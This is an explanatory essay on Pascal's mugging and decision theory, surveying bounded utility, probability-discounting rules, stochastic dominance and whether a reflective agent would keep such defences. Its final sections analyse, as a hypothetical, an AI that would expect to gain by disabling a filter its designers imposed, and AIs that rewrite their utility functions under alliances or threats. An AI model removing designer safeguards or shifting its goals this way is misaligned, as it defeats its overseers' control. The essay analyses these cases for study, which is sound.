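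In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) uses continuity, the axiom that deals with extreme probabilities, to prove that utility must be bounded. If utility has no upper limit, a St. Petersburg game with prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on in utility has infinite expected utility. The game is therefore better than a good day, which is better than an ordinary day. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of playing the game, with an ordinary day otherwise, be worse than a good day for certain. But any nonzero chance of playing has infinite expected utility, so no chance is small enough. If utility is bounded, the game has finite expected utility and this conflict with continuity does not arise.

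Leonard Savage's axioms, which derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences, also imply that utility is bounded. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces the bound to two features of Savage's theory. The possible states of the world divide into infinitely many events that each have positive probability, and every assignment of outcomes to states counts as an available act. An agent with unbounded utility would therefore have to rank acts like the St. Petersburg game.

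The weak point in the first proof is the continuity axiom. Kosonen lists it among the axioms that money-pump arguments support, but Bales found no money pump for it that leads to a sure loss. Russell and Isaacs think continuity is attractive mainly because it is mathematically convenient. They prefer to argue from the infinite version of the sure-thing principle, which does not strictly require a bound.

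Savage's second feature is also open to challenge. *Utility need not be bounded*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes revised axioms that admit everything Savage's do and also allow unbounded utility. These axioms leave the most badly behaved infinite gambles unranked. The post compares this to calculus, where some functions have no integral and nobody concludes that there must be a largest number. A commenter objected that this is like escaping a theorem about voting by excluding the elections that cause trouble, because people do give some probability to being offered such gambles and can say which they would prefer. The author replied that Savage's axioms exclude even more.

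The commenter's point is strong against an agent that gives every possibility some probability, because such an agent cannot exclude a gamble. It is weaker against a theory in which agents face only the gambles that their world contains. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an alternative to Savage's, works this way and allows unbounded utility, although every gamble in it has a finite value. The axioms show that a bound is a standard part of decision theory, but an agent can avoid the bound by ranking fewer gambles.

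### Bets that add up to a loss

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, starts from a result by the philosopher Vann McGee, who showed that an agent with unbounded utility can accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. In a simple version, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and offers bets with stakes in units of utility:

| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins |
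|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first heads is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 |
| 2 | 4 if the first heads is on toss 2 | 12 if it is on toss 3 |
| 3 | 13 if the first heads is on toss 3 | 39 if it is on toss 4 |

In each later bet, too, the win is three times the loss and half as likely, so the expected utility is positive. Yet an agent that takes every bet ends up one unit worse off whenever the coin lands heads. If that happens on toss 3, for example, the agent wins 12 on the second bet and loses 13 on the third. An agent with bounded utility would stop betting once the casino could no longer offer a prize worth more than twice the loss.

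Nobody can take infinitely many bets, as the post acknowledges. An agent that stopped after three would have a 7/8 chance of losing one unit and a 1/16 chance of winning 39, for an average gain of about 1.6. This is a long shot rather than a sure loss, so in practice the dispute is again about fanaticism. McGee granted that people make only finitely many choices but thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on that.

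McGee nevertheless rejected bounded utility. Russell and Isaacs quote his objection that a bound would require people to trade a thousand years of utter happiness, starting at some distant time, for a Snickers bar today, a preference they find weird. They also see nothing obviously wrong with a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, provided the extra life was long enough. But they have argued that such preferences lead to bad choices in infinite cases, and they admit that they are not sure what to think.

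Another argument for bounded utility appeals to what people value. According to *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that if utility had no bound, some prize would be good enough to justify giving up a long and happy life for a tiny chance of winning it. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* reports that imagined utopias seem to approach an optimum as they improve. Someone who cared only about the number of paper clips would never have that experience, because each additional clip would be as much of an improvement as the last.

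A person who values every life equally might not have a bounded utility function. In a discussion of *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, one commenter quotes the reply that "the utility function is not up for grabs". If people do care without limit, the fact that a bound would save them trouble is not evidence that they care less. But the reply is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can value each life equally without its utility being proportional to the number of lives.

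### Nearly worthless gains

Beyond some point, a bound makes even vast gains count for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Second gamble | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

An agent whose utility is close enough to its limit after 10^10 happy years would choose the first gamble to avoid a possible second of misery. This happens with the exponential function above if c is 250 million years and a second of misery is as bad as a second of happiness is good. The additional happy years then count for about a thirtieth as much as the second of misery.

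The result depends on the utility function. The agent chooses the second gamble if c is a billion years, or if c stays at 250 million years but the function is Bx/(x + c), which approaches its limit much more slowly. With that function, the extra second starts to outweigh any number of further years only after about 2 × 10^24 years. Both functions have the same limit and the same initial slope, so under either one the agent would give a mugger at most about p × c. A designer can therefore make the agent less indifferent to large gains without increasing the most it would give a mugger, although every bounded function eventually flattens out.

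A limit on how bad things can get is harder to accept than a limit on how good they can get. Kosonen describes an agent close to its lower limit that would risk a far larger number of unhappy lives for an equal chance of giving one more person a lollipop. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of bad life become less bad. But an upper limit alone would not protect an agent from Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens harm rather than promising a benefit.

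Kosonen also shows that a bound can conflict with the interests of everyone involved. Suppose Alice is offered a gamble that gives her two extra good years of life if a coin lands heads and takes away one if it lands tails. She wants to take it, and it affects nobody else. But a great many other people will have wonderful lives if the coin lands heads and neutral lives if it lands tails. An agent that applies a bounded function to everyone's total well-being gives Alice's gain almost no weight, because on heads the total is already near the limit. Her possible loss keeps its full weight, so the agent declines the gamble for her.

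### Good that already exists elsewhere

The example of Alice works because other people's good fortune changes how much her own counts. Beckstead and Thomas's objection about distant galaxies relies on the same effect. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty might have only trivial value if things had gone very well in those galaxies long ago.

The exponential function avoids part of this problem. An existing amount of good b multiplies the utility of every further gain by the same factor, e^(−b/c), so the agent ranks its options as it would without the distant good. The slower function does not have this property.

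Even the exponential function gives strange results when the value of an option depends on what happened elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians describe an equally happy past but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. To put numbers on the case, let c be a billion lives, and suppose the happy past was worth 20 billion lives. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the histories are false and the past was worth nothing overall. The agent can do one of two things:

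- produce a benefit worth 100 million lives if the histories are true;
- produce a benefit worth one million lives if they are false.

The first option is worth almost 100 million lives in expectation and the second only 100. But if the histories are true, the world is so close to the limit that another 100 million lives add almost nothing. The agent gives the second option about 500 times as much expected utility as the first. Here the bound makes a small probability dominate the agent's choice, which it was supposed to prevent.

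### Muggings of bounded agents

A bound on utility limits what the agent will pay, but not to zero. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives a probability of 10^−16 to the mugger keeping any promise, and the 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day. If his utility rose with each happy day up to a cap of 10^15 days, no promise could be worth more than a tenth of a day in expectation, so he would keep his wallet but could still pay up to one livre. Kosonen notes that a bounded agent might even lose all its money if the mugger kept repeating the offer.

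Pascal would not pay the full 10 livres unless his cap were above 10^16 days, or about 27 trillion years. A person thinking about one life can easily set a cap lower than that. The choice is harder for an agent that cares about the whole future. If c were 10^30 lives, the agent would sacrifice everyone now alive for a wager with a probability of about 10^−20 and a large enough payoff. To value the 10^80 centuries of life in Yudkowsky's estimate roughly in proportion to their number, it would need a c of about that size, and it would then accept such a wager at a probability of around 10^−70.

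A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argued that a limit on utility low enough to matter looks like scope insensitivity, the habit of responding to large numbers as if they were small ones. The commenter added that a limit as high as the numbers in Yudkowsky's mugging makes no practical difference. The post's author replied that the limit was far, but not wildly, above any realistic hope for humanity.

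The first half of the dilemma is overstated. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as others did to save 20,000, but an agent with c set at a billion birds would value saving 20,000 almost exactly ten times as much as saving 2,000. The second half is right about ordinary wagers. An agent with a limit like 3^^^^3 is as exposed as an agent with no limit to any mugger who promises less than that.

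Threats to what already exists are a separate danger, and a low limit makes it worse. Suppose the world already contains good worth 20 billion lives, and someone credibly claims there is a one in 10 billion chance of losing all of it. An agent that maximized the expected number of lives would give up at most two lives to remove the risk. With the exponential function and c at a billion lives, a bounded agent would give up about 47 million. It is so close to its limit that those lives add almost nothing to its utility, while losing everything would lower its utility by nearly the full 1,000 units. The slower function reduces the sacrifice to about 42 lives. With either function, the mugger would gain little by naming a larger number, but he can extract these sacrifices without doing so.

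### Larger stakes and likelier routes

Once an agent with bounded utility can imagine outcomes close to the limit, being able to imagine larger stakes no longer makes it more exposed. In the toy model this happens at four bits. With a higher limit, exposure keeps rising for longer. If the limit were 10^30 units, the best wager would be the ten-bit hypothesis, worth about 10^27 expected units, so an agent would become more exposed with every extra bit up to the tenth.

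An agent with bounded utility still benefits from finding more reliable ways to reach the bound. Suppose its utility is capped at 1,000, and better research raises a plan's chance of reaching the cap from 1 in 16 to 1 in 2. The plan's expected utility rises from 62.5 to 500. Any mugger's offer with a probability below one half then has less expected utility than the plan, whatever the mugger promises, because no payoff can count for more than 1,000. Without a bound, the mugger could always make up for a lower probability by promising more.

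In the same discussion of *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a commenter suggests that an agent with a large but bounded utility function would behave fairly normally. If an enormous prize might exist, the agent does best by keeping its options open, learning more about its situation and staying sane, since these raise its chance of reaching the prize by any route. A more capable agent should be better at finding such routes and have less reason to stake everything on a stranger's promise.

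This protection applies to wagers that compete for everything the agent has, but not to a request for five dollars, which the agent can pay while continuing its main plan. Accuracy matters more than range for such requests. With c at a billion lives, mistaking a probability of 10^−18 for one of 10^−15 raises the most the agent would pay from half a cent to five dollars. An agent that follows its calculations more strictly will also pay every such price it considers fair. Once an agent has nearly reached its limit, almost all it can still gain comes from reducing the remaining chance of losing what it has, so a very capable agent might devote enormous resources to removing minute risks.

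## Ignoring small or outlandish probabilities

Probability discounting rejects the fifth premise, that the agent's decision rule takes tiny probabilities into account. An agent that ignored minute risks would not spend enormous resources on removing them, and it would not pay a mugger even half a cent. In 1714, soon after posing the original St. Petersburg problem, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Some philosophers now call this Nicolausian discounting.

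Kosonen reports that Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that people ought to ignore very small probabilities, whereas Nicholas Smith had argued in 2014 only that they may. Smith also lets the threshold vary between situations and suggests that it might not apply to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. If it doesn't, his view deals with the St. Petersburg game but not necessarily with Pascal's mugging, which may have only two outcomes.

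### The rule and its threshold

The simplest version of the rule has three steps:

1. Choose a threshold, t.
2. Remove from each option every outcome with a probability below t, then divide the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to one again.
3. Choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose t is 1 in 100 and the agent values every dollar equally. A gamble offers a 0.5% chance of $1 million, a 19.9% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The agent ignores the $1 million outcome because its probability is below t, then divides 19.9% by the remaining 99.5% to get a 20% chance of $100. It values the gamble at $20, although the full expected value is about $5,020.

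Proposals for the threshold differ enormously. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his estimate of a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, because reasonable people ignore that possibility. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a man's chance of dying on a given day at 47 and at 37. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row, and he thinks each person may set their own. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger's promise a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion. Using Monton's threshold, he would keep his wallet, but he would hand it over to a mugger he found ten times as credible.

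In the toy model, a threshold of 1 in 100 makes even an agent that can consider a hundred bits choose as the six-bit agent does, and save everyone now alive. Lower thresholds give much less protection:

| Threshold | Longest hypothesis that counts | Expected lives from the best wager |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 bits | about 1.1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 13 bits | about 9 × 10^46 |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 17 bits | about 8 × 10^81 |
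| about 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | about 50 bits | more than 10^700 |

With any of the last three thresholds, an agent with enough range would let everyone alive die for its best wager, because the threshold limits how improbable a wager can be but not how much the agent will give up for one that passes.

### The jump at the threshold

A tiny change in probability can matter a great deal if it crosses the threshold. If t is 1%, an agent would value a 0.9999% chance of winning $1 million at nothing. It would value a 1% chance at $10,000, so it would pay thousands of dollars for an improvement with an expected value of $1. A mugger whose story was just below the threshold would need only slightly more evidence to go from getting nothing to getting everything the agent owns.

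This jump violates the continuity axiom. Kosonen does not find that especially worrying, because the agent at least gets a slightly better chance for its money.

Monton suggests smoothing the jump by also reducing probabilities just above the threshold, so their weight falls gradually to zero. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a defence of discounting on the Effective Altruism Forum, adopts this idea. Smoothing makes the agent less sensitive to small errors near the threshold. But Kosonen points out that a larger payoff can make up for the reduced weight, so a mugger whose story passes the threshold can still succeed by promising more.

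An agent that excludes unlikely states is too insensitive to risks below its threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, observes that it will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a risk of a bad outcome and an equal risk of a far worse one. With Buffon's threshold, it would see no reason to accept a free repair that cut the risk of a gas explosion from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in a billion. If it used the full probabilities to break ties, it would accept the repair but still refuse to pay a cent for it.

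### Dividing outcomes too finely

The rule also depends on what counts as one outcome. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and an operation will add between zero and ten years to a patient's life, with every length equally likely. If the doctor counts in whole years, there are ten outcomes, each with a 10% chance. If she counts in days, there are about 3,650, each with a chance below 1 in 3,000, so she would ignore them all and have no outcomes left to average.

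Kosonen considers counting two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. This stops irrelevant details from multiplying the outcomes, but it does not help the second doctor, whose patient prefers each extra day. A more capable reasoner is likely to face this problem more often, because it can predict in more detail and care about smaller differences. It could lower its threshold until the probabilities of some outcomes were above it, but then it would ignore fewer muggers. Lowering the threshold also fails for a continuous quantity, because every exact value has a probability of zero.

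*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes grouping payoffs of similar size, for example those within a factor of ten of each other, before discarding any as too improbable. If payoffs of very different sizes were grouped, a negligible chance of a huge payoff could count only because it was combined with a negligible chance of a trivial one. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a gamble has a 1 in 1.5 million chance of 10 million units of utility and the same chance of a single unit. Averaging the two gives a 1 in 750,000 chance of about 5 million units, which is above the threshold.

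Even this approach fails for a gamble with two million equally likely payoffs, each a hundred times as large as the last. No two payoffs are close enough to group, so the agent discards them all. The post acknowledges this failure but expresses doubt that any decision theory handles such a gamble well.

Tail Discounting is a more systematic alternative. The agent ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, then ignores the best ones as long as their combined probability is below the threshold, and does the same with the worst. Splitting an outcome into several less probable ones makes little difference, because they stay together in the ranking. In the operation example, the agent ignores only the few shortest and longest extensions of life.

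However, in the gamble with two million payoffs, Tail Discounting removes only the best and the worst. The best remaining payoff is a hundred times as large as the next best, so it supplies 99% of the expected utility. Its probability is one in two million, and the agent would have ignored it if it had been offered alone.

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that discounters cannot escape these problems. They need a procedure to decide which improbable outcomes to ignore, because some gambles consist entirely of improbable outcomes that clearly matter. Any such procedure either gives fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected utility theory or leads to cyclic preferences. According to Cibinel, varying the threshold with the context does not avoid the dilemma.

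The devil's tickets show how a cycle can arise. Each trade lowers the chance of winning by at most a tenth of a percentage point. An agent that ignored differences smaller than one percentage point would accept every trade, yet prefer the first ticket to the last. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests that the agent should keep a running total of the reductions it has accepted. That stops the cycle, but the agent's willingness to exchange one ticket for the next then depends on which ticket it started with.

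### Small risks that add up

A risk that is negligible once may not be negligible when an agent takes it repeatedly. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs raised this problem in 2016. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, so a driver with Buffon's threshold would see no safety benefit in wearing a seat belt on any single journey. But the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100.

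Monton and Nicholas Smith reply that people should evaluate similar choices together. The driver should decide whether to wear a seat belt over a lifetime of journeys, whose combined risk is too large to ignore. This is sensible but requires an account of which choices belong together. A commenter on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that drivers should consider their own future journeys, because any excuse for skipping the seat belt today will also apply tomorrow. But the commenter doubts that donors can count everyone else's donations in the same way, because they have much less influence over other people.

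Risks can also add up across people. Kosonen imagines someone who fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but someone will probably be hit. An agent that judged the shot by its effect on each person separately, ignoring negligible risks, would approve. To avoid this, the agent has to add up the risks to the whole crowd before it applies the threshold.

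Adding up probabilities also helps the mugger. Suppose an agent ignores chances below one in a million, but can think of ten million independent wagers, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of an enormous payoff. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 in 100,000. If the agent evaluates the wagers together, it may give up a great deal to pursue them all. A less capable agent that could think of only a thousand would ignore them. Grouping choices therefore protects an agent from accumulated risks but makes it more exposed to mugging as it finds more wagers.

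### The Independence Money Pump

Discounting also violates the independence axiom, and Kosonen thinks this is the most serious problem. Suppose again that an agent ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 and values every dollar equally. It prefers a 40% chance of $1,000 to a sure $100. But its preference reverses if it must first win a draw with a 2% chance of success. The first option then becomes a 0.8% chance of $1,000, which the agent ignores. The second becomes a 2% chance of $100, which it values at $2.

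A merchant can exploit the reversal:

1. The agent starts with a ticket that has a 2% chance of winning $100. The merchant promises that, if the ticket wins, the agent may exchange the $100 for a 40% chance of $1,000.
2. Before the draw, he offers another ticket with the same chance of $100 but no right to exchange the prize. It costs $1 on top of the old ticket.
3. The agent looks ahead. If it keeps the old ticket and wins, it will make the exchange, because it values a 40% chance of $1,000 at $400. Keeping the old ticket therefore amounts to a 0.8% chance of $1,000, which it values at nothing.
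4. The new ticket is worth $2, or $1 after the fee, so the agent pays.

The agent has paid a dollar for a 2% chance of $100. It could have had the same chance for free by keeping its ticket and declining the later exchange. An agent that maximized expected value would keep the ticket and plan to make the exchange, since a 0.8% chance of $1,000 is worth $8.

A discounter that doesn't look ahead might avoid the loss, because it would see the merchant's first offer as a fee for something it already had and refuse. But Kosonen shows that the merchant can reverse the trades. The agent starts with a 0.8% chance of $1,000, which it values at nothing, and pays $1 to replace it with a 2% chance of $100. If it wins, the merchant offers a 40% chance of $1,000 in place of the $100, and it accepts. Together, the trades give the agent the same 0.8% chance of $1,000 that it started with, but it has paid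 $1.

An agent that does not look ahead can also end up pursuing the long shots it meant to ignore. In another of Kosonen's examples, the threshold is just below 1 in 100. The agent can first risk a cent for a 1% chance of $10. If it wins, it can risk the $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000, and if it wins again, it can risk the $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million. The agent accepts each bet, although it would have ignored a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million offered as a single bet. A mugger who could split an incredible promise into steps like these would keep each step's probability above the threshold.

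The agent could instead make a plan and stick to it. If it resolved to decline the later exchange, it could safely refuse the merchant's fee. Kosonen objects that sticking to a plan can be disastrous when the ignored outcome is bad. To put numbers on her example, suppose a machine has a 2% chance of developing a fault. If it does, leaving it on has a 49% chance of killing a thousand people and otherwise earns a cent, while switching it off earns nothing. If there is no fault, the machine earns a cent.

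The agent ignores the 0.98% chance of both a fault and a disaster. Its best plan is therefore to leave the machine on even if a fault appears, since that makes the cent more likely. If a fault does appear, an agent that sticks to this plan accepts a 49% chance of a thousand deaths for a cent. Even an agent that does not usually stick to its plans would lock the controls beforehand if it could.

Kosonen also considers a rule against paying more for a plan the agent could get for less. The rule blocks the merchant's offer, but he can get around it by slightly changing the odds on the new ticket, so that the agent is no longer buying exactly what it had. She concludes that none of the replies works.

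The argument does show that discounting has a flaw that expected utility theory lacks, at least for gambles with finitely many outcomes. The practical danger depends on the threshold. At Monton's threshold, the merchant's first ticket would need roughly a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of winning, so the prize would have to be worth about a quadrillion dollars for the agent to pay even a dollar. A low threshold therefore makes this money pump hard to run, but it also leaves the agent open to more Pascal's muggings.

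### Outlandish outcomes

A threshold treats all events of the same probability alike. A warlord's offer to release medicine if it snows in Los Angeles can have the same chance of saving lives as a stranger's promise to save them by magic. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek wants an agent to be able to refuse the stranger without ignoring the warlord, even if the two offers have the same expected value.

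Kaczmarek distinguishes how improbable an event is from how much it would change one's picture of the world. Ten heads in a row is improbable but consistent with the laws of physics, while interdimensional magic would require revising them. His first proposal is that an agent may ignore any outcome far enough from its best understanding of the world.

That proposal fails when the agent is unsure which understanding is right. Suppose someone is evenly divided between two theories of quantum gravity. Under one, turning on a device in their garage would destroy the world, while under the other, such destruction would violate the laws of nature. If the destruction has a distance of 1 under the first theory and 100 under the second, its average distance is 50.5. It may therefore seem remote enough to ignore, although the person gives it a 50% chance.

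Averaging can also single out the wrong outcome. Kaczmarek describes three possible events and three models of the world, with a different event as the natural one in each model. Two of the models have a credence of 49% each, and the third has only 2%. The third model's natural event is fairly remote in the other two models but never extremely remote, so its average distance is about 98, while the other two events average about 102. With a cutoff of 100, the agent may treat the least credible model's natural event as certain.

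His final rule therefore uses probability again, but applies it to models instead of outcomes. An agent may ignore an outcome that occurs only in models to which it gives very little credence, both individually and combined. Snow in Los Angeles is improbable within models that almost everyone accepts, so the agent must take the warlord's offer seriously. Magic that saves a quadrillion people occurs only in models that hardly anyone believes, so the agent may treat paying the stranger as a sure loss.

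The rule would stop a mugger from overcoming disbelief simply by raising the reward. He might begin with a believable promise, but on our present understanding of the world there are limits to what anyone can do, so he would eventually have to promise something outlandish. Kaczmarek does not claim that the rule prevents all exploitation, since the warlord could be lying about the medicine. He also permits agents to ignore outlandish outcomes without requiring them to, and is inclined to let them gamble on magic if they wish.

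Martin Smith, a different philosopher from Nicholas Smith, reached a similar view in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*. Both he and Kaczmarek ignore outcomes because they are far-fetched, not merely because they are improbable. But as Kaczmarek reads him, Martin Smith would also allow people to ignore the chance of saving children if it snows. Kaczmarek suspects that his own rule handles uncertainty about what counts as normal better.

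Kaczmarek's rule matches most people's reactions to the two offers, but it protects a reasoner less as the reasoner takes more models seriously. Yudkowsky's mugger claims to have powers from outside a computer simulation. Under the rule, someone who gives almost no credence to living in a simulation may ignore him. A reasoner that has considered the arguments and gives the idea a 5% chance cannot call it outlandish. The mugger may have only a 10^−50 chance of telling the truth even if the simulation exists, but the rule does not allow the reasoner to ignore improbable events within a model it takes seriously. With unbounded utility, one credible model that sets no limit on the stakes is enough to make the reasoner vulnerable to the mugging again.

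Considering more models does not always have this effect. Credences add up to at most one, so no more than 1,000 separate models can each have a credence of 1 in 1,000. A reasoner that divided its picture of the world into millions of detailed models might give each one a tiny credence. Requiring the ignored models to have a tiny combined credence prevents it from ignoring them all. But the reasoner then needs a threshold for that combined credence, and a way to choose which improbable models to ignore when together they exceed it.

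Ignoring small probabilities can also lead an agent to dismiss discoveries too readily. A physicist in 1890 who gave almost no credence to any theory that allowed nuclear weapons could have ignored such weapons under this rule, however much was at stake. A more capable physicist who gave some credence to such a theory would have had to consider them. Taking more models seriously can therefore make an agent better at noticing real dangers but also easier to mug.

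### Stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) tries to separate ordinary gambles from Pascal's mugging without choosing a threshold. He turns stochastic dominance, one of Wilkinson's premises, into a complete decision rule, under which an agent may choose any option that no other available option dominates.

Suppose that one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket is not better whatever happens, because it pays nothing on heads. But it stochastically dominates the first, because it is at least as likely to reach every level of payoff and more likely to reach $2:

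| Payoff of at least | Chance with the heads ticket | Chance with the tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 100% |
| $1 | 50% | 50% |
| $2 | 0% | 50% |

Hardly anyone would defend choosing the heads ticket, but dominance alone seems to rule out too few choices. It would allow someone to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first option is more likely to save at least one person.

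Tarsney's answer relies on the same effect as Wilkinson's argument about ancient Egypt, in which uncertainty about the rest of the world lets one option dominate another. Suppose an agent can either do nothing or take a gamble with equal chances of saving two lives and causing one death. If the agent is unsure enough about the world's total value, the gamble is nearly twice as likely to raise the total to any given level as to lower it below that level, so it dominates doing nothing.

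The same uncertainty has much less effect on long shots. Tarsney supposes that the agent is 95% sure that the background total lies within 500 lives of its best guess. In both of these gambles there is also a 50% chance of causing one death:

| What the gamble might achieve | Chance needed for a higher expected value than doing nothing | Chance needed to dominate doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Save 2 lives | 25% | about 25.2% |
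| Save 2,000 lives | 0.025% | about 0.3% |

For the ordinary gamble, dominance requires almost the same choices as expected value. It requires taking the long shot only if the chance of success is at least 0.3%, about twelve times the minimum under expected value. Raising the payoff from 2,000 lives to a googolplex would hardly change that threshold, so a mugger would gain almost nothing by promising more.

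The minimum chance depends on how uncertain the agent is about the background total, which Tarsney measures by the width of the narrowest range that has a 50% chance of containing that total. A long shot can dominate saving one life for certain only if its chance of success is at least roughly one divided by that width. With a width of a billion lives, the minimum is about one in a billion. An agent would then be free to decline a 10^−30 chance of saving 10^52 lives, although its expected value is 10^22 lives.

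The less a mugger asks for, the lower the probability at which paying can become obligatory. If an agent values a life at $5 million, five dollars are worth a millionth of a life. By the same reasoning, a big enough promise could make paying obligatory if its chance of being true were above about 10^−15. Tarsney accepts that his view may require some choices that seem Pascalian, but he thinks the case for dominance is strong enough to outweigh the intuitions against them.

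If one option is rationally better than another only when it dominates, then paying and refusing are both permissible when neither dominates the other. An agent that wanted to follow expected value strictly could therefore still give everything to a mugger. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls this view absurd and prefers to use dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Dominance can still compare some gambles with infinite expected values, but using it only as a backup would leave the ordinary mugging to expected value.

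An agent with less uncertainty would have fewer of these obligations. If the width were a thousand lives instead of a billion, the agent would have to give up saving one life for certain in favor of a long shot only when the long shot's chance of success was above roughly 1 in 1,000. Learning more about the world could therefore allow an agent to turn down more wagers.

The reasoner is unlikely to learn enough for that, at least if it cares about the whole universe. Tarsney notes that cosmologists know of no upper limit on the size of a finite universe, and that present observations cannot distinguish between a very large finite universe and an infinite one. A reasoner that took larger universes seriously would also become more uncertain about the total. If the width of its uncertainty grew to 10^100 lives, dominance could require it to give up a sure life for a chance of about 10^−100.

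## Whether a reflective agent would keep its defence

A limit on utility or a threshold for probabilities protects an agent only while the agent keeps it. According to the sixth premise, once a capable reasoner examines its own values and decision rule, it will discard any defence added from outside. Whether it would do so depends mostly on whether the defence is part of the values or decision rule it uses to make that choice.

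### Judging a change by the present rule

An agent deciding whether to replace its utility function can only judge the alternatives by its current one. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. It asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, so it will probably keep the one it has. An agent evaluates a new decision rule in the same way, by predicting what it would do under that rule and valuing the results by the old one.

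In the toy model, where longer hypotheses are less probable but put far more lives at stake, suppose three agents can all consider hypotheses of up to ten bits. One values every life equally without limit, one caps its utility at 1,000 lives, and one ignores probabilities below 1 in 100. Each considers copying the others before it chooses a wager:

| Agent judging the change | Value of choosing as the unlimited agent does (ten bits) | Value of choosing as the capped agent does (three bits) | Value of choosing as the discounting agent does (six bits) |
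|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | about 1.2 × 10^27 | 64 | about 1.1 billion |
| Capped | about 1 | 64 | about 16 |
| Discounting | 0 | 64 | about 1.1 billion |

Each agent does best by its own standard by staying as it is. The capped agent can see that the unlimited agent expects to save far more lives, but it does not value the extra lives enough to want to change.

The sixth premise does hold for a restriction placed on an agent whose utility remains unbounded. Suppose designers gave the unlimited agent a filter that blocked every hypothesis longer than three bits. The agent would expect to save about 10^27 more lives by disabling it. An agent that could consider only hypotheses of up to five bits would expect to save about a million more. The wider an agent's range of hypotheses, the more it expects to gain by removing the filter. It might still leave the filter alone if it expected its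 designers to prevent the removal.

An agent with unbounded utility may have no reason of its own to adopt a bound, even to avoid a guaranteed loss. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* explains that such an agent can accept an infinite series of bets that guarantees a loss. But each bet raises its expected utility, so for any finite number of bets it would rather take them all than adopt a bound that made it stop. If it considered every hypothesis a computer could run, its expected utilities would not converge, so it could not use them to rank possible changes to itself.

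### Why a discounting agent would bind itself

The discounting agent is content with its rule when it makes a single choice, but not always when it makes several. In Kosonen's money pump, it pays a merchant $1 to be rid of the right to exchange a possible $100 prize for a 40% chance of $1,000, because it knows it would use that right. Suppose it could change itself before it met the merchant:

| Change | Result | Value by the present rule |
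|---|---|---|
| None | Pays $1 for a 2% chance of $100 | $1 |
| Resolve never to make the exchange | Has a 2% chance of $100 | $2 |
| Maximize expected value from now on | Has a 0.8% chance of $1,000 | $0 |

The agent would keep its defence, but it sees a gain in binding its future self to the plan that looks best today, when the $1,000 prize is still too improbable to count.

This repair can make the agent too rigid. Suppose it ignores probabilities below one in a million, and gives a lower probability than that to a mugger ever opening the sky and proving he is honest. It would then accept a cent to bind itself never to pay, even if a mugger did this. If the sky did open, the agent would be unable to act on evidence it now found convincing.

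### Changes that remove a defence by stages

An agent can also approve each of a series of changes and end up with goals it would never have chosen at the start. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants paperclips forming an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks. To trust each other, they both adopt a utility function that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their shared function, the extra thumbtacks make up for losing every paperclip, so they agree, and the AI that began by wanting paperclips now wants to get rid of them.

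An agent with bounded utility could lose its defence in a similar alliance. If it gave half the weight to its own function and half to an ally's unbounded one, the combined function would be unbounded, and a mugger could exploit the ally's half. A far-sighted agent could insist on capping that half too. Miller and colleagues suggest a more general precaution, in which the agent's new function strongly penalizes any later change that would be worse by its original function.

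### Immunity to muggings

Miller and colleagues accept that agents usually protect their goals, but they think an AI might change its utility function to influence others. They say this would usually require that the AI expects the change to produce better results by its old function, that it cares how other agents treat it, and that those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

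Miller and colleagues apply this to Pascal's mugging with an AI that maximizes paperclips. A stranger claims to control an infinitely large universe and threatens to destroy all the paperclips in it unless the AI hands over a small amount of resources. The AI would give in even if it assigned the threat a probability of only 10^−12. They suggest that the AI might therefore change its utility function to make itself immune.

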